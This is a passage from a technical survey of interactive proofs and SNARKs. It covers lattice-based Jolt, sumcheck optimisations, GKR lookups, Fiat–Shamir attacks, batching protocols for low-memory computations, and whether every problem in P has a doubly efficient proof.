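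A version released in September 2026 is faster. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports more than two million cycles per second on a MacBook's processor and more than ten million with its GPU, with a roughly 10,000-fold overhead. A SNARK is a short argument that the prover sends as a single message, and here each one takes up less than 100 kilobytes.

Much of the gain comes from a new commitment, Akita, which relies on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) instead of elliptic curves. Akita lets the prover compute with 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones. A large quantum computer would also break elliptic-curve commitments, while lattices are supposed to resist one. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, the kind Akita uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings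 on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using it against the US encryption standards would take far more resources than earlier attacks, but expects improvements. Justin Thaler, who works on Jolt, concluded that the attack would take too long at practical settings to change Jolt's estimated security, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026).

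### Sumcheck over small values

For runs of about a billion cycles, Jolt's prover spends 65 to 70 percent of its time on sumcheck. One reason is that not all multiplications take the same time, a difference the operation count in the folding example leaves out. On the M4 Max, Dao and colleagues measured 0.36 nanoseconds for the product of two small integers and 10.5 nanoseconds for the product of two 256-bit field elements.

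The values in a program's record are mostly small integers. But a random challenge is a large number, so after the first fold every entry in the table is large. The method in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Bagad, Dao and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps using the small values for the first several rounds, which include most of the work.

In the table of eight values, the prover adds neighbouring pairs before any challenge arrives, which gives 1, 3, 1 and 5. After the challenge 5, the second message has the values (1 − 5) · 1 + 5 · 1 = 1 and (1 − 5) · 3 + 5 · 5 = 13, the same as in the table above. Only four multiplications involve the challenge, however long the original table was. The number of prepared sums grows quickly with each further round, especially for products of many factors, so the prover eventually switches to folding.

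The extended version saves more work, for example by summing many products as plain integers and reducing the total modulo p only once. Together, these changes made one of Jolt's sumchecks 10.9 times faster. On a run so long that the older prover ran short of memory, the sumcheck was 58 times faster, taking 2.1 seconds instead of 121. It now accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of the total proving time, so speeding it up further would barely reduce that total. A prover can also save memory by recomputing values instead of storing the table. On the same long run, this reduced the additional memory from 8.6 gigabytes to 18 megabytes but took 2.7 times as long.

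### Lookups, credentials and neural networks

GKR itself has found a new use inside larger arguments. Suppose a prover has committed to a long list of values and wants to show that they all appear in a table. If the list is 3, 3, 5 and the table is 3, 5, 7, then

1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5) = 2/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5) + 0/(X − 7).

The numerators on the right count how often each entry occurs. If the list contained a 4, the left side would have a fraction with denominator X − 4, which no fraction on the right could match. The verifier picks a random X, and the prover shows that the two sums are equal.

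In *Improving Logarithmic Derivative Lookups Using GKR* (2023), Shahar Papini and Ulrich Haböck use a binary tree of gates to add the lookup's fractions in pairs. The tree is shallow and regular, so it suits GKR. The prover commits only to the values and the counts, and uses GKR to prove the intermediate sums.

Google's Longfellow system uses sumcheck to prove facts about identity documents, for instance that the holder of a digital driving licence is over 18, without revealing the licence. The hard part is proving that the issuer's signature is valid. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat (2024) have the prover commit to random numbers and use them to mask its sumcheck messages. The prover then uses a second, hash-based argument to show that the unmasked messages would have passed the verifier's checks. A proof for one signature takes 60 milliseconds, and a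 phone can produce the whole proof for a standard digital licence in about 1.2 seconds.

A neural network consists mostly of matrix products, which sumcheck can prove with little extra work, and simple nonlinear functions, which lookups can handle. *zkCNN* (Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang, 2021) proved the output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters in 88 seconds. The proof was 341 kilobytes, and checking it took 59 milliseconds. For language models with 13 billion parameters, *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes on a GPU to prove one inference, which takes a GPU seconds at most to run. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes.

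### Removing the interaction

Sumcheck is interactive, but all these systems send the proof as a single message, using a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. Whenever the verifier would send a random challenge, the prover instead computes one by applying a public hash function to everything it has sent so far. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks. The method works only for public-coin protocols, since the prover has to know the challenges.

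With hashing, changing the message also changes the challenge, so a cheating prover can't choose its message to fit a known challenge. But it can try many messages in private until it gets a lucky challenge. In a field of about 2^61 elements and with polynomials of degree 3, that takes about 8 · 10^17 attempts on average. These odds are harmless in a live conversation, but a cluster computing a trillion hashes per second would succeed in about nine days. Non-interactive systems therefore use fields of at least 128 bits. Sumcheck loses little security as computations grow, since its error is proportional to the logarithm of their length. In many hash-based systems the error is proportional to the length itself, which means a loss of about 30 bits of security for a billion steps, as a16z crypto points out.

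The usual security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, a function whose every output is an independent random choice. Under this assumption, Fiat–Shamir is sound for sumcheck because a cheating prover has only a small chance of escaping detection in each round. Real hash functions are short public programs, and theorists had long known of artificial protocols for which Fiat–Shamir is unsound with any such function. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that, for many standard protocols, soundness can't be derived from the usual kinds of cryptographic assumption by the usual kind of proof.

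### False proofs from a standard protocol

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (*How to Prove False Statements*, 2025) found the first failure in a protocol that people use. The protocol combines GKR with a polynomial commitment so that the prover can supply part of the input. For every hash function, they construct a circuit and an accepting proof of a false statement about that circuit.

The weakness arises because the challenges come from a hash function, which the circuit itself can compute. In the interactive protocol, nothing inside the circuit can depend on coins that the verifier has not yet tossed.

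The attack also extends to useful programs. For any circuit and any desired output, Khovratovich and colleagues construct a second circuit that computes the same function, and an accepting proof that it produces the desired output. Any security guarantee must therefore depend on how the circuit is written, not just on what it computes. The attacker needs influence over the circuit, and in the most practical version of the attack chooses it after seeing the hash function. In other versions the circuit does not depend on the hash function, but those versions need very deep circuits or additional assumptions.

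Opinions differed on how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), called the paper exciting in theory but expected no practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. Matthew Green was more worried about the reasoning behind deployed systems. He warned in *How to prove false statements part 2* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) that idealized models of hash functions can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality. Some programs that compute the hash function also have practical uses. Many systems shorten their proofs by proving that a verifier accepted an earlier proof, and that verifier has to compute the hashes.

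One defence is to choose a hash function that the permitted circuits are too shallow to compute. This suits a system with a few fixed circuits better than a virtual machine, which has to accept any program. Another is to require a proof of work before each challenge. Such puzzles already increase the computation needed to try many messages, but checking a solution takes little computation, and a circuit can receive the solution as part of its secret input. zkSecurity points to a 2026 analysis showing that a single proof of work can't stop both kinds of attack if checking it takes less computation than solving it.

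In plain GKR, the verifier knows the entire input and no commitment is necessary. For this case, Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang showed in 2021 how to build special hash functions that make the non-interactive version sound, assuming that a standard lattice problem is sufficiently hard.

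## Proofs for computations that use little memory

The program that replaces x with x² + 1 about a billion times is too deep for GKR, but it needs fewer than 100 bits of memory. Since 2016, researchers have developed protocols for any machine that runs for T steps with S bits of memory, however deep the corresponding circuit. The verifier's time is polynomial in S and grows much more slowly than T.

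### Splitting a long computation

All the protocols begin with the claim that the machine gets from one configuration to another in T steps. The prover sends the configurations at λ − 1 equally spaced times in between, which turns one claim about T steps into λ claims about T/λ steps each. With λ = 1,024, the prover for the billion-step program sends 1,023 configurations, about 12 kilobytes in total, and each new claim covers about a million steps.

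If all the shorter claims are true, so is the original one. But checking each separately takes λ times as much work as checking one, so the verifier's work grows as fast as the computation.

Checking only a few randomly chosen claims takes little work but is unsafe. A dishonest prover can reach a wrong result by running the program correctly except for altering the stored number once. Only one of the 1,024 claims is then false, and a verifier that checks ten of them misses it 99 percent of the time.

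The verifier therefore needs batch verification, a way to check k claims at once that takes much less work than checking each separately and still rejects if even one claim is false. The protocol used to prove IP = PSPACE does this with little communication, but its prover takes exponential time.

### Checksums and unique certificates

*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020, revised from a 2016 paper) presents the first efficient method. It explains the method on a simpler problem, in which every true claim has exactly one certificate. For example, the only certificate for the claim that a number's smallest prime factor ends in 7 is the list of the number's prime factors in increasing order.

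Suppose the prover has k such certificates and turns each into a PCP. The protocol requires the prover to send a checksum first, to keep it from making up entries to suit the verifier's questions.

1. The prover writes the k proofs as the rows of a table and sends the parity of each column.
2. The verifier picks a few columns at random, the same ones for every row.
3. The prover sends the entries of all k rows in those columns.
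4. The verifier checks that every row passes the PCP's test and that the entries match the parities.

Assume that one claim is false and the prover answers correctly for all the others. Each true claim has only one correct proof, so the rows for the true claims are fixed in advance. Together with the parities, they determine the remaining row. The prover is therefore committed to a proof of the false claim before seeing the questions, and the PCP's test will probably reject that proof.

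A prover that gives wrong answers in two rows can escape detection. If the same false claim appears twice, the prover can leave both rows out of the parities and later make up the same answers for each, which cancel out. A longer checksum, built from an error-correcting code, prevents this. With about d·log k bits per column, it can determine all the rows if the prover deviates from the correct proofs in at most d of them.

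A prover that deviates in more than d rows can still pass, but the verifier can then catch it by asking for the complete proofs of about k/d rows chosen at random. With 5k/d rows, the chance of missing every deviation is below 1 percent. To hide one false claim, the prover has to give wrong answers about many true ones. The verifier can detect those wrong answers too, because a true claim has only one correct proof and the verifier can recognize it.

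For a million claims and d = 1,000, the checksums take up about as much space as 20,000 proofs, and the sample adds about 1,000 more, ignoring constant factors. Sending every proof would mean sending a million. The parties can save more by applying the whole procedure again to the sampled rows instead of sending their proofs.

This argument fails if a true claim has several certificates, because the prover could then switch between them. No one knows how to batch certificates for all of NP, and some evidence suggests it is impossible. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result that any NP problem with sufficiently efficient batch proofs also has proofs that hide which certificate the prover used, even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. Many NP problems probably have no such proofs.

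### Unambiguous interactive proofs

A claim about T steps of a deterministic machine also has a unique certificate, the complete record of the run. This record is too long for the verifier to read, so Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum replaced certificates with interactive proofs in which each message is unique.

An interactive proof is unambiguous if the prover has only one strategy that works, even for true claims. More precisely, the definition prescribes a prover message for every point in the conversation. If the prover follows the prescription until round i and then sends anything else, the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − ε over the coins it has yet to toss, whatever happened before. When the claim is false, the prescription has the prover admit this in its first message, so a cheating prover has to deviate at once. Every unambiguous proof is therefore also sound.

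Sumcheck and GKR are both unambiguous. In the earlier sumcheck example, the verifier rejected when the prover sent 4X instead of X + 5, even though the claimed sum was correct. Zero-knowledge proofs are not unambiguous, because an honest prover randomizes its messages to hide its secrets. Repeating a protocol reduces its soundness error but doesn't make it less ambiguous, because a prover can deviate in just one copy.

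To batch k unambiguous proofs, the parties run them in parallel. The verifier uses the same coins in all of them, and in each round the prover sends only a checksum of its k messages. If the prover deviates from the protocol in at most d of the proofs, the checksums commit it to particular messages before it sees the next coins, so the ordinary soundness of the proofs applies.

If the prover deviates in more conversations, the verifier again picks a sample, but now it can't just ask for the full conversations, because the coins are no longer secret and the prover could construct a different conversation that fits them. The verifier therefore restarts each sampled conversation from every round, with fresh coins from that point on. If the prover's first wrong message came in round i, the restart from round i will probably expose it.

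The verifier must also avoid reading k whole conversations. Reingold and colleagues use what are now usually called interactive oracle proofs, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of the prover's messages. Each message has to be a low-degree extension, because otherwise the prover could change a single bit and the verifier would probably miss it. Two different low-degree extensions differ in almost every position. Batching multiplies the number of positions the verifier reads, so after each batching step the parties run another protocol to reduce it.

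### The 2016 bounds

The construction builds proofs for long computations from proofs for shorter ones. For the billion-step program, the verifier could run 1,024 steps by itself. Batching 1,024 claims about runs of that length gives a proof for about a million steps, and batching 1,024 of those proofs covers the whole program. In general, if each level multiplies the length of the computation by T^δ, there are about 1/δ levels.

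For a machine with time T and memory S, Reingold and colleagues prove the following bounds, where poly(S) means a polynomial in S:

- The honest prover takes T^(1+O(δ)) · poly(S) steps.
- The verifier takes n · polylog(T) + T^(O(δ)) · poly(S) steps.
- The parties exchange T^(O(δ)) · poly(S) bits.
- The number of rounds is (1/δ)^(O(1/δ)).

The proof is public-coin. If T is polynomial in n, δ can be any small constant, and the proof then has a constant number of rounds and n^δ · poly(S) communication. If the memory S is also at most n^σ, for a small enough constant σ, the verifier runs in near-linear time. GKR's prover would take time exponential in n^σ for the same computation.

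Some dependence on the computation's memory is unavoidable. If the communication and the verifier's memory are both at most B, a machine can decide the claim with memory polynomial in B by working through all possible conversations.

The factor n^δ is probably unavoidable too if the number of rounds is constant. A standard transformation compresses a constant number of public-coin rounds into two messages but raises the communication to a constant power. If the communication grew more slowly than every power of n, all polynomial-time computations with little memory would have two-message proofs that take barely more than linear time to check. Reingold and colleagues consider such a general speedup unlikely.

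The protocol also covers randomized computations. The verifier picks a short random string and sends it to the prover, and both use a generator by Noam Nisan to expand it into all the random bits the machine needs. With these bits, a machine with little memory behaves almost exactly as it would with truly random ones. Once the string is fixed, the computation is deterministic.

For a computation that takes more than polynomial time, T^(O(δ)) stays polynomial in n only if δ shrinks as T grows, so the number of rounds is no longer constant. With δ chosen this way, the 2016 protocol has a polynomial-time verifier for computations that use polynomial memory and run in time T = n^((log n)^c), for a small constant c.

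### Interactive proofs of proximity

The later protocols replace the sampling step with an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. The verifier must accept inputs that have a certain property and reject inputs that are far from having it, meaning that many entries would have to change. It may accept an input with only a few wrong entries, since it would probably never read them.

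Reingold and colleagues obtained proofs of this kind for polynomial-time computations that use n^σ memory on inputs of length n. If an input differs from every correct one in at least √n places, their verifier detects this in n^(1/2+O(σ)) steps. The main factor in this bound, √n, is a million for an input of a trillion bits.

In batch verification, the input is a table with one row per claim. Berger and colleagues adapted a 2020 protocol by Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum that shrinks such a table. Suppose the table has 1,024 rows, and at least 64 of them would have to change for it to satisfy some condition. The prover and verifier first use GKR to turn the condition into claims about values of the table's low-degree extension, and then fold the table.

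1. They split the table into a top half and a bottom half of 512 rows each. The claims about the extension split in the same way.
2. The verifier picks a random rearrangement of the bottom half.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r, and the parties add r times the rearranged bottom half to the top half. They combine the claims in the same way.

The rows are rearranged because wrong rows may be at the same positions in both halves. If 32 wrong rows in the top half lined up with 32 in the bottom half, the folded table would have only 32 wrong rows. After a random rearrangement, few of them line up, so the smaller table has almost as many wrong rows as the larger one.

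After four folds, 64 rows remain. Each combines 16 original rows, and nearly all are wrong. The prover sends the 64 folded rows in full. Rows that satisfy the combined claims must differ from the true folded rows almost everywhere, so the verifier can pick a few at random and keep only the 16 original rows behind each. This leaves a much smaller table and a new condition that the table's true contents violate.

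The 2020 protocol counted wrong bits instead of wrong rows. This is a poor measure for conversations, because the protocol would remove far fewer rows if a prover changed just one bit in each conversation. The version by Berger and colleagues moves entries only within their columns and guarantees a reduction based on the number of wrong conversations.

### The 2025 protocol

The 2016 verifier has to see some of the prover's answers from each of the k conversations, so the prover must send at least k bits in every batching step. Berger and colleagues avoid this by having the prover use GKR to show that a verifier would have accepted all k conversations summarized by the checksums. The circuit for this check is shallow because the conversations can be checked in parallel.

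The 2025 protocol also handles restarts more efficiently. Restarting a proof with ℓ rounds from every round produces ℓ conversations. The 2016 protocol treats these as one conversation with messages ℓ times as long, and the extra length accumulates with each repetition. The 2025 protocol treats them as separate rows of the table. This gives the table ℓ times as many rows, but a longer checksum lets the folding step remove the extra ones.

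As a result, batching k proofs multiplies the number of rounds by only polylog(k), and the length of each message by about ℓ · polylog(k). After i levels of splitting, the messages have grown by a factor of (log n)^(O(i²)). This is still polynomial in n if i is at most about √(log n/log log n). Each level can extend the computation by a factor polynomial in n, so the protocol covers times up to

T = n^(O(√(log n/log log n))).

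The memory must be polynomial in n. The verifier then runs in polynomial time, and the prover takes T · poly(n) steps.

### Four steps on a table of configurations

The 2026 protocol by Chen and colleagues is simpler and applies more widely. Their predecessors built a batch protocol for arbitrary unambiguous proofs and then applied it to machines, whereas Chen and colleagues batch the claims about the machine directly. A claim about T steps determines all its intermediate configurations, so these can replace the conversations in the unambiguous proofs.

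Let Batch(T, k) be the protocol for k claims about T steps each. It uses a table with one row per claim. Each row lists the starting configuration, the λ − 1 configurations in between and the final one. Only the prover writes out the whole table.

1. **Checksums.** The prover sends a checksum of each column. Any two tables with the same checksums differ in at least 2d + 1 rows.
2. **Fewer steps.** Neighbouring entries of the table make up kλ claims about T/λ steps. The parties run Batch(T/λ, kλ) on these claims. The verifier does not look at them, and instead ends up with a simple test that the table must pass.
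3. **Proof of proximity.** The parties run the row-wise proof of proximity for the property that the table matches the checksums and passes the test. About k/d rows remain, together with a new condition on them.
4. **Fewer claims.** The parties run Batch(T, k/d) on the remaining rows, which also checks the new condition.

When T is small, a shallow circuit can check all the claims, so the parties run GKR on it. When k is small, the prover sends the whole table, and the parties then only need to reduce the number of steps.

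In a small example, a machine stores one number modulo 101 and replaces x with x² + 1 in each step. There are four claims, each about four steps, with λ = 2 and d = 1. The prover falsely claims that the machine gets from 3 to 5.

| Claim | Start | True value after 2 steps | True value after 4 steps | Claimed value after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 2 | 26 | 93 | 93 |
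| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 88 | 15 | 15 |

The checksum of a column consists of the sum of its entries and the sum of its entries each multiplied by its row number, both modulo 101. For the true middle column, these are 18 and 5. Two different columns with the same checksum differ in at least three entries. If they differed in only two, changes that cancel in the plain sum would not cancel in the weighted one.

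The prover might replace the middle value in row 3 with 1, because the machine does get from 1 to 5 in two steps. The checksum is then (19, 8). The column 5, 26, 1, 88 is the only one with this checksum that differs from the true column in at most one entry, so the prover has in effect committed itself to it. One of the eight two-step claims, that the machine gets from 3 to 1, is false. Because the recursive call in step 2 is sound, the committed table will almost certainly fail the resulting test. Any other table with the same checksums differs from the committed one in at least three rows, and so from the true one in at least two.

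The prover might instead send a checksum that matches no nearby column, such as (19, 5). Raising a single entry by 1 would produce the required sum, 19, but it would also raise the weighted sum by the row number, which is never 0. Every table with that checksum therefore already differs from the true table in at least two rows, so step 2 isn't needed.

Either way, more than d rows of the true table would have to change for it to match the checksums and pass the test, which is the distance that the proof of proximity requires. The rows that remain after step 3 may all come from true claims, but their true configurations violate the new condition. The prover must therefore defend another false claim in step 4, about a smaller table.

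The argument depends on the machine being deterministic. If a table has the right starting configurations and every transition in it is correct, it must be the true table. A table that ends in a false result therefore contains at least one incorrect transition that step 2 can find.

### What the recursion costs

With d = λ, each call to Batch leads to two others, one with fewer steps and more claims, and one with the same number of steps and fewer claims. If T = λ^ρ, every path through the recursion reduces the number of steps ρ times. It can reduce the number of claims only as many times as earlier splits have increased it. The number of such paths is the Catalan number C_ρ, which is less than 4^ρ. For 2^30 steps and λ = 64, ρ is 5 and there are 42 paths. On one of them, the computation splits into about a billion claims about single steps, which a shallow circuit can check together.

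The verifier's work is the number of paths times a polynomial in λ and S. A larger λ means fewer paths but more work on each. Chen and colleagues balance the two by setting λ to about 2^(√log T), which makes ρ about √log T. The verifier then takes 2^(O(√log T)) · S² steps, ignoring smaller factors. For T = n^(log n), √log T equals log n, so the verifier's time is polynomial in n if the memory is also polynomial in n.

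These bounds are meant for very long computations, and their constants are large. In the full protocol, d is 96 · λ · log(Tk) times a security parameter, and the prover sends every table with fewer than d² rows in full. For the billion-step program, d is over 500,000 and d² is over 250 billion, which is more than the number of steps, so the prover would send every table in full and the verifier would save nothing.

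### Why further progress is hard

The 2016 and 2025 constructions use batch proofs as a black box, so they would work with any batch protocol. Chen and colleagues point out a limit to this approach. If proving k claims together takes c times as much communication as proving one, then i levels of splitting multiply the communication by c^i, and a computation of n^i steps needs about i levels.

Let n be 2^20, about a million. With c = 2, the proof for a computation of n^20 steps, which is n^(log n), takes 2^20 times as much work as the base proof, a factor of n. For n^400 steps, the factor is 2^400. To reduce it to n, c would have to be at most 2^(1/20), or about 1.035.

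Going beyond n^(O(log n)) in this way would therefore require "rate-1" batch proofs, in which proving k claims takes only 1 + o(1) times as much communication as proving one, where o(1) tends to zero. Even twice as much communication would be too much. Chen and colleagues expect rate-1 proofs to be hard to construct and consider their direct method more promising, but so far that method has not gone beyond n^(O(log n)) either.

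### Comparing the protocols

The table leaves out factors that depend only on the desired soundness error. In the last three rows, the range of T applies when the computation uses polynomial memory and the verifier runs in polynomial time.

| Protocol | Prover | Verifier | Rounds | Range of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKR with repeated squaring | poly(T · 2^S) | n · poly(S) | poly(S, log n) | polynomial, with S = O(log n) |
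| Reingold and colleagues | T^(1+O(δ)) · poly(S) | n · polylog(T) + T^(O(δ)) · poly(S) | (1/δ)^(O(1/δ)) | n^((log n)^c) for a small constant c |
| Berger and colleagues | T · poly(n) | poly(n) | (log n)^(O(i)) for T = n^i | n^(O(√(log n/log log n))) |
| Chen and colleagues | poly(T, S) | about 2^(O(√log T)) · S² | about 2^(O(√log T)) | n^(O(log n)) |

If we ignore the constants in the exponents, then for n = 65,536 the 2025 protocol covers computations of n² steps and the 2026 protocol covers computations of n^16 steps.

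For polynomial-time computations, the 2016 protocol needs a constant number of rounds, the 2025 protocol needs a polylogarithmic number, and the 2026 protocol needs 2^(O(√log n)), which grows faster than every power of log n but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Each round adds a network delay, so the 2016 protocol still has the best guarantee for ordinary delegation. It is also the only one of the three with a near-linear verifier. In the 2026 protocol, the first configuration contains the whole input, so S is at least n and the factor S² is at least n².

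All three protocols lose their advantage when a computation uses a lot of memory relative to its running time. If a machine takes n² steps and uses n cells of memory, the S² in the 2026 verifier's running time is as large as T, so running the program directly is at least as fast.

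## Whether every polynomial-time computation has such a proof

The known general protocols cover computations that are shallow or use little memory. No one knows whether every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, has a doubly efficient interactive proof. The exponent in the honest prover's running time may depend on the problem, so n^100 steps is acceptable for a hard enough problem. The verifier must run in near-linear time whether the best algorithm takes n^2 steps or n^50, because a verifier whose exponent could also grow could solve the problem without the prover.

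Hardly any problem outside P can have such a proof. Goldreich points out that one computer can run both the honest prover and the verifier, then output the verifier's decision, which solves the problem in randomized polynomial time.

### What the known protocols leave out

GKR's verifier runs in near-linear time if the circuit's depth is at most about n. For polynomial-time computations with memory S, Goldreich gives the running time of the 2016 protocol's verifier as about n + S²·n^δ, where δ can be any positive constant. This is close to linear if S is at most √n. With n cells of memory, it is about n^(2+δ), which is much less than the time needed to run a computation of n^5 steps but far from linear. Goldreich asks whether S² can be replaced by S, which would extend near-linear verification only to computations with linear memory.

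Neither family of protocols helps with a program that is deep and also uses a lot of memory. For example, a program might read n numbers, fill a table of n² cells with their pairwise products, and set x to the first number. In each of the next n³ steps, it adds the content of the cell at position x mod n² to x², reduces the sum modulo a large prime, and stores the result both as the new x and in that cell.

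For n = 1,000, the table has a million cells and the program runs for a billion steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the obvious circuit has at least a billion layers, too many for GKR. The protocols for low memory do no better, since S² is at least 10^12. In both cases, the verifier would save no time compared with running the program itself.

Some problems have proofs that do not depend on depth or memory. In the maximum flow problem, the task is to send as much as possible through a network of pipes from a source to a destination. The prover can give the verifier a flow and a cut, which is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the destination. No flow can exceed the total capacity of a cut, so a flow equal to that capacity is the largest possible. The verifier can check this in linear time. But such certificates use special properties of the problem,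 and the table program has no obvious certificate of this kind.

Answering this question for one of the hardest problems in P doesn't answer it for the whole class, though complexity theorists often settle questions about a class that way. Evaluating a circuit that is written out in full is one of the hardest problems in P, but it takes only about as many steps as the circuit has gates, so the verifier can do it without a prover. Translating the table program into such a circuit produces at least n³ gates, which the verifier doesn't have time to read.

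### The memory obstacle

The main reason to doubt a positive answer is a limit on memory. Goldreich proves that a machine with near-linear memory can solve every problem that has a doubly efficient proof. The argument has three steps:

1. A near-linear-time verifier can send, receive and toss only a near-linear number of bits.
2. A machine can therefore use near-linear memory to compute the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept.
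3. By completeness and soundness, this probability is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one, so the machine can tell them apart.

For the second step, the machine goes through the possible conversations one at a time, as in the easy half of IP = PSPACE. It takes the highest acceptance probability among the possible replies where the prover speaks, and the average over the outcomes where the verifier tosses a coin. Suppose the verifier sends one random bit and the prover replies with one bit. After a 0, the two replies lead to acceptance with probability 0.2 and 0.4, and after a 1, with probability 0.1 and 0.2. The best prover achieves 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, an average of 0.3, so the claim is false.

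The number of conversations is exponential, but the machine only has to store the current conversation and one number for each bit in it. If a public-coin conversation has a million bits, numbers of 24 binary digits are precise enough, because the rounding errors add up to at most 0.06. The machine then needs about three megabytes to store the conversation and the numbers, although it may have to go through 2^1,000,000 conversations.

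If every problem in P had a doubly efficient proof, near-linear memory would therefore be enough for all of P. An algorithm that takes n^50 steps can fill up to n^50 memory cells, but another algorithm, possibly much slower, would have to solve the same problem with little more than n cells. By the same argument, if the verifier took n^10 steps for every problem in P, memory of about n^10 would be enough for all of them.

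### Why the question is hard to settle

Nobody knows whether every problem in P can be solved with near-linear memory. If they all can, then P and PSPACE are different classes, because by the space hierarchy theorem some problems can be solved with n² memory but not with near-linear memory. Showing that every polynomial-time computation has such a proof would therefore also separate P from PSPACE, which nobody has done.

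Most complexity theorists expect P and PSPACE to differ, so this consequence does not make a positive answer unlikely. The conjecture that P ≠ NP would imply that they differ. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that conjecture was still open on 24 November 2026, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. But a proof of P ≠ NP would not remove the memory obstacle, because P could differ from PSPACE and still contain problems that need n² memory.

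A negative answer would also be a breakthrough. It would settle another question that has been open for decades, whether any problem in P needs more than logarithmic memory. If none did, the 2008 protocol would give every problem in P a doubly efficient proof.

### Simulating time with less memory

In 2025 Ryan Williams made surprising progress on the memory question. He proved that about √(T log T) memory is enough to simulate T steps of a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer whose memory is several tapes, each with a head that moves one cell at a time. The previous bound, T/log T, was 50 years old.

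The simulation divides the run into blocks of b steps. A head can reach only about b cells during a block, so the result of a block fits into about b bits and depends on the results of just a few earlier blocks. Tracing these dependencies backwards gives a tree of height T/b, and the simulation must compute the value at its root. Ordinary recursion would store a b-bit value at every level, or about T bits in all. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found an algorithm that uses far less memory, about b + (T/b) log b bits, by adding intermediate results to memory that is already in use and subtracting them later. Oded Goldreich's commentary on the theorem, *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, gives the best choice of b as √(T log T), which makes the two terms about equal.

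For a run of a million steps, ignoring constants, each block has about 4,500 steps and the tree has height 224. The simulation uses a few thousand bits of memory instead of a million, but it takes far longer, because a full binary tree of height 224 has 2^224 leaves, or more than 10^67. The original run has only about 224 different blocks, but the simulation doesn't have enough memory to store their results, so it recomputes them repeatedly.

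Williams's theorem therefore doesn't lead to doubly efficient proofs. If the parties applied a protocol for low-memory computations to the simulation, the honest prover would have to carry out the simulation, which takes time exponential in roughly √T. The verifier wouldn't save time either. Among the known protocols with exponential-time provers, the fastest verifier takes time about equal to the simulation's memory times the logarithm of the simulation's running time. Both factors are about √T, so the verifier would take time about T.

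The theorem weakens the memory obstacle. When T is n², the simulation needs only near-linear memory, so memory is no reason to doubt that computations of up to about n² steps on multitape machines have doubly efficient proofs. When T is n^5, the simulation needs about n^2.5 cells, and the obstacle remains. Fitting all of P into near-linear memory this way would require replacing the exponent 1/2 with arbitrarily small exponents. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announces joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that extends low-memory simulation beyond multitape machines.

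In October 2026 an OpenAI model reduced the exponent to 2/5 for machines with a single tape, a result listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). On these machines, computations of up to about n^2.5 steps now fit into near-linear memory. But a single tape is a severe restriction, because the head has to travel back and forth to compare distant data. A computation that takes T steps on several tapes can take about T² steps on one, and the new bound then gives memory T^(4/5), which is worse than Williams's. The result again bounds memory, and a memory bound of S guarantees only that the running time is at most exponential in S. A doubly efficient proof would need a simulation that is also fast.

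### Fast and small at the same time

A problem may have one algorithm that is fast and another that uses little memory, but none with both properties. The known protocols need a single algorithm with both, while the memory obstacle only requires that each kind exist. Goldreich states two conjectures about this gap and asks for a proof of at least one of them, or evidence against it. The first is that every problem in P that can be solved with √n memory has a doubly efficient proof, even if the low-memory algorithm is slow. The second is that every problem with a doubly efficient proof has a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses near-linear memory.

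Goldreich does not predict whether either conjecture is true. If the second is, a positive answer for P would be much harder to believe, because it would mean that every polynomial-time algorithm could be replaced by one that needs little more memory than its input takes up and still runs in polynomial time.

In their more recent protocols, Berger and colleagues and Chen and colleagues work towards a different goal, a polynomial-time verifier for every computation that uses polynomial memory, however long the computation runs. Chen and colleagues call this a doubly efficient IP = PSPACE. Achieving it would not settle the question for P, because the exponent in the verifier's running time could still grow as the memory increases from n² to n³ to n^10 cells.

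### Arguments for all of P

Every polynomial-time computation has such a protocol if it only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power, in which case it is called an argument. The memory obstacle no longer applies because, in an argument, some conversations convince the verifier even when the claim is false. A machine that searches for the best prover strategy will find these conversations, so its search no longer distinguishes true claims from false ones.

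Kilian's protocol, in which the prover compresses a PCP with a hash function, already works for all of P in a constant number of rounds. Goldreich notes that it also works for every problem solvable in randomized polynomial time. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, these are exactly the problems that have doubly efficient arguments, since no other problem can have one. In 1994 Silvio Micali used the Fiat–Shamir method to make the protocol non-interactive, so the security proof relies on a random oracle.

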